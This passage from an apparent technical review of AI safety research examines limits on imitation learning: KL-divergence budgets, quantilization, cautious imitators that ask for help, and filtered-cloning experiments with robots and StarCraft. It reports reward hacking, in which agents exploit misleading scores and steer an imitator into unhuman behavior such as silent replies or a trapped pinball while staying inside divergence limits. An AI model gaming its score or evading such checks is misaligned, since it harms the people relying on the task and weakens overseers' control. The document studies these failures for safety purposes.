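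The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It starts with every computer program that could predict what a person does, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and shifts weight toward those that predict well. A few extra instructions can make any program that imitates the person perfectly stop imitating and maximize the score once event E has happened. Until E happens, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The altered program therefore keeps a fixed fraction of the original's weight, and that fraction depends only on the length of the extra instructions.

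Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives some probability to maximizing the score, even if no person would ever do so. An agent can switch to that behavior at a limited cost in divergence. Their proof shows that some policy gets a score above any target v short of the maximum, while its divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is at most

$$K(E) + K(U) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \text{ bits.}$$

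Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, h is the history so far, ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to that history, and d is a constant for the planning code. The formula doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound either. More data helps only because simple events stop being new once they have occurred, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. There is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet, such as the arrival of step number 2¹⁰⁰, and the agent can imitate people until it does. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

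Suppose the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. Developers often set divergence limits per token, and a limit of 0.08 nats per token would allow an agent that much divergence in about 8,700 tokens.

The theorem describes an idealized learner that no computer could run, and it shows that a high-scoring policy is available, not that training will find it. Cohen and colleagues treat this learner as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and argue that any failure in it may also appear in real systems as they come closer to it.

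### The experiment with the silent teacher

The teacher-and-student experiment described earlier tested whether any of this happens in practice. A small sentiment model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1. An empty reply got 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies before the conversation reached its limit of 256 tokens, so the student could get a high total score if both it and the teacher said nothing.

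A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and with a heavier penalty it never learned anything. The experiment instead used a network that could not exceed a budget for total divergence over the whole conversation, and this budget was raised gradually during training. Three agents had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10. The analysis leaves out one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

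Besides switching to empty replies, the agents with 20 nats changed from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee empty replies, but the agents with that budget used almost all of it to make them more likely. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time, and the 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents 82 percent of the time.

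Lowering the divergence per token by making conversations longer didn't reduce empty replies. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The results also suggest how the triangle inequality fails in practice. A policy that always behaves a certain way can stay within 10 nats of a model only if the model gives that behavior a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to a student's remarks. If they are right, the agents were further from the people who wrote the training data than from the model trained on it, but nobody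 checked the data. The experiment also supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unhuman behavior while staying close to the imitator, but the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to whether it was the best strategy.

### What carries over to filtered imitation

Because the divergence does not obey a triangle inequality, the clone can be an excellent model of the quantilizer and still have infinite divergence from people, even though the quantilizer's divergence from people is log(1/p). Total variation and Hellinger distances do obey a triangle inequality, so the corrected bound can use them.

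Like the Bayesian imitator, a clone gives some probability to behavior that its data can't rule out. But after filtered imitation, the system only samples from the clone and doesn't search for the behavior that scores best. If the altered programs hold a millionth of the weight, the clone follows one of them about one time in a million. An optimizer with a KL budget of 2.3 nats could raise that probability to about 20 percent.

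Selecting from the clone's output at run time brings back some of this danger. How much depends on p and on whether the system selects whole attempts or single actions. A top-tenth filter on whole attempts adds at most 3.3 bits of selection in total, while one on single actions can add that much at every step. In the example with 1,000 bits of extra instructions, about 300 steps would add enough selection to make the switch likely, if the scorer favored it at every step. Best-of-n sampling with a large n also brings back the danger, as does further reinforcement learning of the clone.

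The type of limit also matters. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an optimizer has only a limit on total variation distance, every action it makes more likely maximizes its score, even when it has a perfect model of a trustworthy person. An optimizer would therefore put the whole error allowance ε on the best-scoring actions, and the corrected bound's worst case would be realistic if those actions are harmful. Filtered imitation has the same allowance, but training errors determine which actions receive it.

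Filtering may also cause the imitator to learn the wrong rule. Every kept recording fits the rule "do what good people do here", but it also fits "do anything that scores above the cut". In a new situation, the second rule can allow actions that no person would take. A model trained to imitate unfiltered behavior should be less likely to learn the second rule, because many of its examples break it.

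### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This imitator keeps a set of models of the demonstrator, made up of every model whose current weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives that action. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

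Suppose a clerk's imitator receives an unfamiliar complaint and has two models left in the set.

| | Refund | Apology | Forward to a lawyer | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the first model is the true one, the clerk never forwards such complaints to a lawyer, and neither does the imitator. More generally, if the true model is in the set, the imitator is no more likely to take any given action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it. The chance that the true model ever leaves the set is at most α divided by its initial weight.

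Requests for help also provably become rarer, since the expected sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. In an experiment, the imitator learned from a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client left. The theorem's upper bound on the sum of the cubes for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the experiment is far more encouraging than the proof.

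For a single decision, this imitator would restore the cost bound without the term εM. Suppose its models describe the filtered behavior Q, and the true one is in the set. The actions it takes on its own are then at most 1/p times as likely as among people. If it asks for help with probability θ, and the person who answers acts as people ordinarily do, then

$$\mathbb{E}[c] \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{p} + \theta\right)\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

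With p = 0.1 and θ = 0.3, hidden cost is at most 10.3 times the human average, however large the worst harm is. (The people's answers would have to pass the filter before they joined the training data, or the models would drift back toward ordinary behavior.)

The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. Even without filtering, each step can make an action 1 + θ times as likely as it is for the demonstrator, and these factors multiply. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to cause a rare event, but that limit falls only as a power of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator, so making an event a thousand times rarer among people lowers the limit only slightly.

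The cautious imitator's probabilities never exceed the person's, so a limit on an agent's KL divergence from the imitator also holds for its divergence from the person, and the agent can't do anything the person never does. But the limit gives little protection against things people do rarely. If the person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something and the limit is 10 nats, an inequality in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) allows the agent a probability of up to 77 percent.

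The guarantee depends on the set of models containing an exact description of the demonstrator, which is unlikely for any real set. Someone must also choose α without knowing that description's initial weight, and people must be available to answer queries. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently for realistic tasks, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it as a base for language models.

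The obvious approximation is to train several clones on the kept demonstrations and have the system ask for help when they disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* cites a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which an imitator was more robust when it deferred to the demonstrator in such cases. But clones with the same data and design may make the same mistakes, and then the system would not ask for help. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such ensembles where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible account of what the demonstrator would do.

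## Experiments with filtered human demonstrations

Designers can't calculate a clone's error from its training loss, so only experiments can show how well a filter limits harm that its score leaves out. These experiments have to measure some of that harm, as Carey did in a short 2019 paper that Cohen and colleagues cite as a workshop contribution. Most other tests of filtered demonstrations measure only how well the clone does its task.

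### Three games with misleading scores

Carey changed three standard test problems so that the learner sees a score that differs from the true reward.

| Task | Score (U) | True reward | Human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is, added up over time | −1 for every time step | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Length of the attempt plus distance covered | 3,835 |
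| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | 380 |

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley at about position −0.5 and must reach a finish line at 0.5, on the hill to the right. The attempt ends at the line, so a car that waits just short of it keeps adding to its score. Waiting at 0.4 for 50 time steps adds 20 to the score and subtracts 50 from the true reward.

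Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg. People who leaned forward tended to hop better, so leaning is a reasonable sign of skill, but a program can also lean until it falls over. In Video Pinball, a player can keep earning points by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to hold it there. Carey assumes that the designer wants a high score without this trick.

Only the pinball task meets the conditions of the cost bound. In the other two tasks, the score can also leave out large benefits, so only exact imitation has a guarantee.

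Carey recorded the Mountain Car attempts by playing the game. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper attempts in about four hours, which is less than four seconds per attempt. The paper lists 1,462 Hopper attempts by one of them and 2,273 by the other, which adds up to 3,735, so one of its figures is off by 100. The pinball games came from a public collection of recordings of people playing Atari games.

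For each task, Carey trained an imitator on all the attempts, several quantilizers on the attempts with the highest total scores, and a maximizer that used reinforcement learning to raise the score. The values of p are uncertain because Carey's description of the method gives a range from 12.5 to 50 percent, while the caption to the results lists 50, 25, 10 and 1 percent. The caption is probably right, since the discussion of the results refers to a quantilizer at 1 percent.

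### Better than maximizing, but rarely better than imitation

The maximizers got high scores but low true rewards on all three tasks. The car stayed on the hill, the robot fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball. The quantilizers had higher true rewards than the maximizers every time.

Plain imitation was a harder baseline to beat. On Hopper, the quantilizer with p = 1 percent did much better than the imitator, but the milder filters made little difference. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is true of the maximizers but not of imitation on Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The imitators also beat the maximizers on those two tasks, so the quantilizers' wins over the maximizers there are evidence for learning from people, not for filtering.

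One likely reason for the poor results is how few attempts a strict filter leaves.

| Task | All attempts | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | 450 | 225 | 90 | 9 |
| Hopper | 3,835 | 1,918 | 959 | 384 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | 190 | 95 | 38 | 4 |

When only 1 percent of the games were kept, the pinball program had to learn from images of about four games. On Hopper, 38 attempts of average length last just over two minutes in total, but each input is a short list of numbers, so a small network can learn from far fewer examples.

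The two failures seem to have different causes. On Mountain Car, the score rose as p fell, so the filter worked as intended, but the true reward got worse because the score was misleading. On Video Pinball, the score showed no clear trend, even though Carey used it to choose the clones' training data. This suggests that the clones were too inaccurate for the filter to matter much.

Neither result contradicts the cost bound, which limits harm but doesn't guarantee an improvement over imitation. The strictest filter can test the bound only if people have the ball trapped less than 1 percent of the time. Otherwise, the hundredfold increase that the bound allows would let a program trap it all the time. Carey measured and plotted the hidden cost of every program, but doesn't compare it with the human average divided by p.

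The success on Hopper is even weaker evidence for the bound, because the program there didn't choose actions at random. People controlled each of the robot's three joints with a pair of keys, which let them push the joint forward, push it back or leave it alone. A separate network for each joint learned to predict these choices, and the program applied the average of that network's predictions. If a network predicted a forward push 60 percent of the time and a backward push 40 percent of the time, the program pushed forward with a fifth of full strength, every time. No person could have done that with the keys, so the density ratio for this action is infinite. Strict filtering clearly made the robot hop better, but the cap of 1/p can't have kept it from falling over.

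### Filtered cloning on machine-made data

Filtering gives much larger and more consistent gains in Omori and colleagues' comparison with Decision Transformers. Their filter kept the top 10 percent of attempts with the walking, hopping and running robots in D4RL, and every successful attempt with the simulated robot arm in Robomimic. Successes made up 16 percent of the recordings for lifting a cube and 18 percent for putting a can in its container, so the caps on the density ratio are about 6.1 and 5.4.

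The first three rows below are average scores over three datasets each. The last two are success rates, at the best point during training.

| Recordings | Clone of all data | Clone of the best attempts | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre program | 53.9 | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| A program's learning history | 14.6 | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| A mediocre program mixed with an expert | 47.7 | 104.6 | 104.3 |
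| Lifting a cube | 46% | 94% | 92% |
| Placing a can | 45% | 84% | 79% |

As in the 2021 *Decision Transformer* experiments, the filter helped most where good and bad attempts were mixed together. It slightly lowered the score on one hopping dataset, where all the attempts came from a single mediocre program.

The Decision Transformer was about twice the size of the filtered clone and took about three times as long to train, but it gained little from this. Omori and colleagues suggest that this is because, when the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, the desired reward given to the model as input only marks each attempt as good or bad, which is the same information a filter uses. On the can task, removing the failures from the Decision Transformer's training data raised its success rate from 79 to 89 percent.

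All of these recordings came from programs. Robomimic also includes human demonstrations, some from skilled operators and some from a mixed group, but Omori and colleagues left them out because earlier work had found that ordinary cloning already does well on them. That choice suited their question about Decision Transformers, but it means the gains come from data in which most attempts at the arm tasks failed. A team that records competent people should expect smaller gains. Omori and colleagues judged the imitating programs only by the reward or success that the filter had already used, so the results provide no evidence about hidden cost.

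### Keeping what a robot can copy

Even when every human demonstration succeeds, some are better to learn from than others. A person may be able to pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot that tries the same grip will often drop it. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing et al., 2025) proposes Demo-SCORE, a method that finds demonstrations the robot can't reliably copy by having it attempt the task.

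The method first trains a clone on all the demonstrations and saves copies of it at several points during training. Each copy attempts the task a number of times, and a person or a program records which attempts succeed. For each copy except the last, a very small network learns from that copy's attempts to predict, from the robot's position at any moment, whether the attempt will succeed. To avoid using a network that has overfit to one copy's behavior, the method keeps the one that best predicts the last copy's results. This network scores each original demonstration by its average predicted chance of success, and a new clone is trained on the demonstrations that score above a threshold.

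One simulated task was putting a square nut on a peg. The data mixed 100 or 200 demonstrations from a skilled person with between 20 and 400 from simple scripts that grasped the nut in other ways. Policies cloned from all the data succeeded 79.9 percent of the time, averaged over six mixtures, while policies cloned from the filtered data succeeded 94.4 percent of the time. Adding the robot's own successful attempts to the training data, without filtering the demonstrations, gave 88.2 percent. Filtering also raised success rates to over 90 percent on a second simulated task, inserting a peg into a socket with two arms, but all the demonstrations for that task came from scripts.

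The filter kept between 33 and 84 percent of the nut demonstrations, depending on the mixture, so the cap on the density ratio was between 1.2 and 3. This filter was much milder than one that keeps only the top tenth, yet it removed almost three-quarters of the failures. Strict selection was unnecessary because the main problem was a few unreliable methods that the filter could remove completely.

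In the experiments on real robots, people provided 40 demonstrations of putting a spoon in a rack, 50 each of moving a chocolate bar and picking up a marker pen, and 120 of picking a strawberry out of a crowded plate. Filtering raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points, almost 30 on average, with 30 trials for each clone. On a long task that involved filling a cup with jellybeans, the filtered clone finished 20 percent of the time, while the original never finished.

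Many of the discarded strawberry demonstrations approached the fruit from above instead of from the side, and many of the discarded pen demonstrations gripped the edge of the cap. Chen and colleagues doubt that people looking through the recordings would have noticed these problems.

The same threshold applies to all demonstrations, so the problem of unequal fractions returns. If the robot usually fails when the spoon lies in an awkward place, the network may give a low score to every demonstration that starts there, even if the grip is good, and few or none of them will pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reduce the range of situations the clone has seen, and they recommend it only for the last stage of training.

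These papers report only success rates. A robot that bruised a strawberry or scratched a rack would count as successful if the object ended up in the right place, so filtering for this kind of success could make such damage more common without it showing in the results.

### Removing the bad parts of a demonstration

A person who makes a mistake in one step of a long task may do the rest well. *Good in Bad* (GiB; Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the good steps and discards the others. Without a measure of quality, its filter treats whatever differs from the majority as an error, on the assumption that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones.

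GiB works in two stages. A neural network first learns to summarize each moment of a demonstration as a list of numbers, z, while also sorting whole demonstrations into consistent and inconsistent ones. It then splits every demonstration into steps, such as picking up a mug or closing a drawer. For each step, it calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the summaries in the consistent demonstrations, and measures how far any given moment lies from them:

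$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

For a single number instead of a list, this distance would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. GiB averages the distance for each recorded step and removes the steps with the highest averages. The designers choose how many steps to remove.

Five people without technical backgrounds, aged 31 to 61, gave demonstrations in simulation after a brief tutorial. Clones trained on their demonstrations alone often failed completely, so Sojib and colleagues mixed 20 or 30 of them with 30 or 40 from an expert on the team. For a test on a real robot, two team members recorded 40 good demonstrations and 20 deliberately bad ones, because they considered it unsafe to let beginners make mistakes with the real arm. The table gives success rates, and its third column is for clones trained only on the demonstrations that the researchers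 knew to be good.

| Task | All demonstrations | Known good demonstrations | GiB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 34% | 45% | 49% |
| Put a mug in a drawer | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Make coffee | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| Seven-step kitchen task | 79% | 77% | 87% |
| Real robot, drawer | 15% | 15% | 70% |

The differences in simulation are modest. The difference on the real robot is very large but hard to interpret. An earlier method that discards whole demonstrations reached 45 percent on the robot, while knowing exactly which demonstrations were bad gave only 15 percent. So the results must depend heavily on something besides the removal of errors, possibly chance differences between training runs.

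A bad filter can also greatly reduce performance. One rival method lowered the success rate on the coffee task from 73 to 10 percent.

The best result on the nut task came from removing 40 of the 140 recorded steps (70 demonstrations of two steps each). That keeps about 71 percent of the steps, so a particular way of doing a step can become at most 1.4 times as common as it was among people. Because GiB filters steps separately, these caps multiply over a whole attempt. In the seven-step kitchen task, keeping 71 percent of the recordings of each step would allow a particular way of doing the whole task to become about ten times as common.

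Selecting for typical behavior affects hidden costs differently from selecting for a high score. It tends to remove rare behavior, including both harmful behavior and good habits. In one coffee demonstration, the robot nudged a fallen coffee pod upright, and the distance peaked at that moment because hardly any other recording showed this. Sojib and colleagues would like a future version to recognize recoveries and train on them.

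They warn that learning from flawed demonstrations can make a robot unsafe, but their tests measure only completed steps and tasks. They did not record collisions, spills or excessive force, which are the kinds of harm a cost bound would have to cover.

### StarCraft players and their replays

The robot experiments used at most a few hundred human demonstrations, too few to test a strict filter. The video game StarCraft II has millions of recorded games, called replays. Two players compete to gather resources, build armies and destroy each other's bases, and each player has an official skill rating from 0 to about 7,000.

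In 2019, DeepMind used these replays in the first stage of training AlphaStar, which later played at the level of the best human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training a clone on 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, the top 22 percent. They then fine-tuned it on 16,000 winning replays with ratings above 6,200. Fine-tuning raised the clone's win rate against a strong built-in opponent from 87 to 96 percent in matches between two players of the same faction.

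Against human players, the fine-tuned clones had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84 percent of players. This was only slightly above the lowest rating in the first set of replays and about 2,500 points below the lowest in the second. Under Vinyals and colleagues' rating formula, a player at 3,699 would beat one at 6,200 roughly once in 200,000 games. Although the last stage of training used only expert play, the clones remained far below expert level. Small mistakes probably accumulate quickly in a game with thousands of decisions and about 10²⁶ possible actions at each one. AlphaStar reached the top level only after 44 days of reinforcement learning.

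*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) later tested what happens without the first stage. Each game supplies two demonstrations, one from each player. The win rates are measured against a built-in opponent.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Share of all | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | 100% | 84% |
| Players above 6,000 | 64,894 | 2.3% | 65% |
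| Players above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | 1.2% | 51% |
| All players above 3,500, then wins above 6,200 | 21,836 in the second stage | 0.8% | 89% |

Strict filtering alone made the clone much worse, even with tens of thousands of demonstrations left. This is the tradeoff between quantity and quality from the 2021 experiments, now with human data and on a far larger scale. Fine-tuning on the best games avoided most of the loss. (Mathieu and colleagues trained only one model for each row, because the runs were expensive.)

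The first row also reflects more than plain cloning, because the model received each player's rating as an input during training and the researchers set that input to its highest value in the tests. The model was therefore already set to imitate the best players, which may explain why fine-tuning added only 5 points.

A milder filter might have worked without the first stage. Mathieu and colleagues found that training on only 10 percent of the demonstrations, chosen without regard to quality, was almost as good as training on all of them. A filter that kept the best 10 percent would therefore have lost little from having less data, but they don't report testing one.

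Their tests also cast doubt on how well results from program-generated data carry over to human demonstrations. They tried several methods that do well on smaller benchmarks, most of which use recordings of programs. Advantage-weighted regression, the standard way to apply exponential weights, did no better than cloning or fine-tuning, and neither did a method that conditions on the final result.

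The fraction in the last row understates how selective the process was, because the 2.8 million demonstrations were what remained of nearly 5 million games after the researchers had removed weaker players. The second stage kept about 0.2 percent of all the play in those games. If the clone had copied the remaining play exactly, a habit could have become at most about 450 times as common as it was among all players. Considering only the second filter would give a cap of 127.

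*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source project that applied the same method to 309,571 replays. Changing how often training sampled different kinds of examples raised the win rate from 68 to 85 percent. Fine-tuning on 1,500 games in which at least one player was rated above 6,200 then raised it to 90 percent, so the filter accounted for the smaller part of the improvement.

The StarCraft teams tested their filtered clones for playing strength but not for hidden harm. The replays would allow such a test because they record everything the players did. For example, researchers could treat the worker rush as the harm. This is a common tactic in which a player attacks early with the units that normally gather resources. The researchers could count how often it occurs in all the replays and check whether a clone of the top tenth uses it more than ten times as often.
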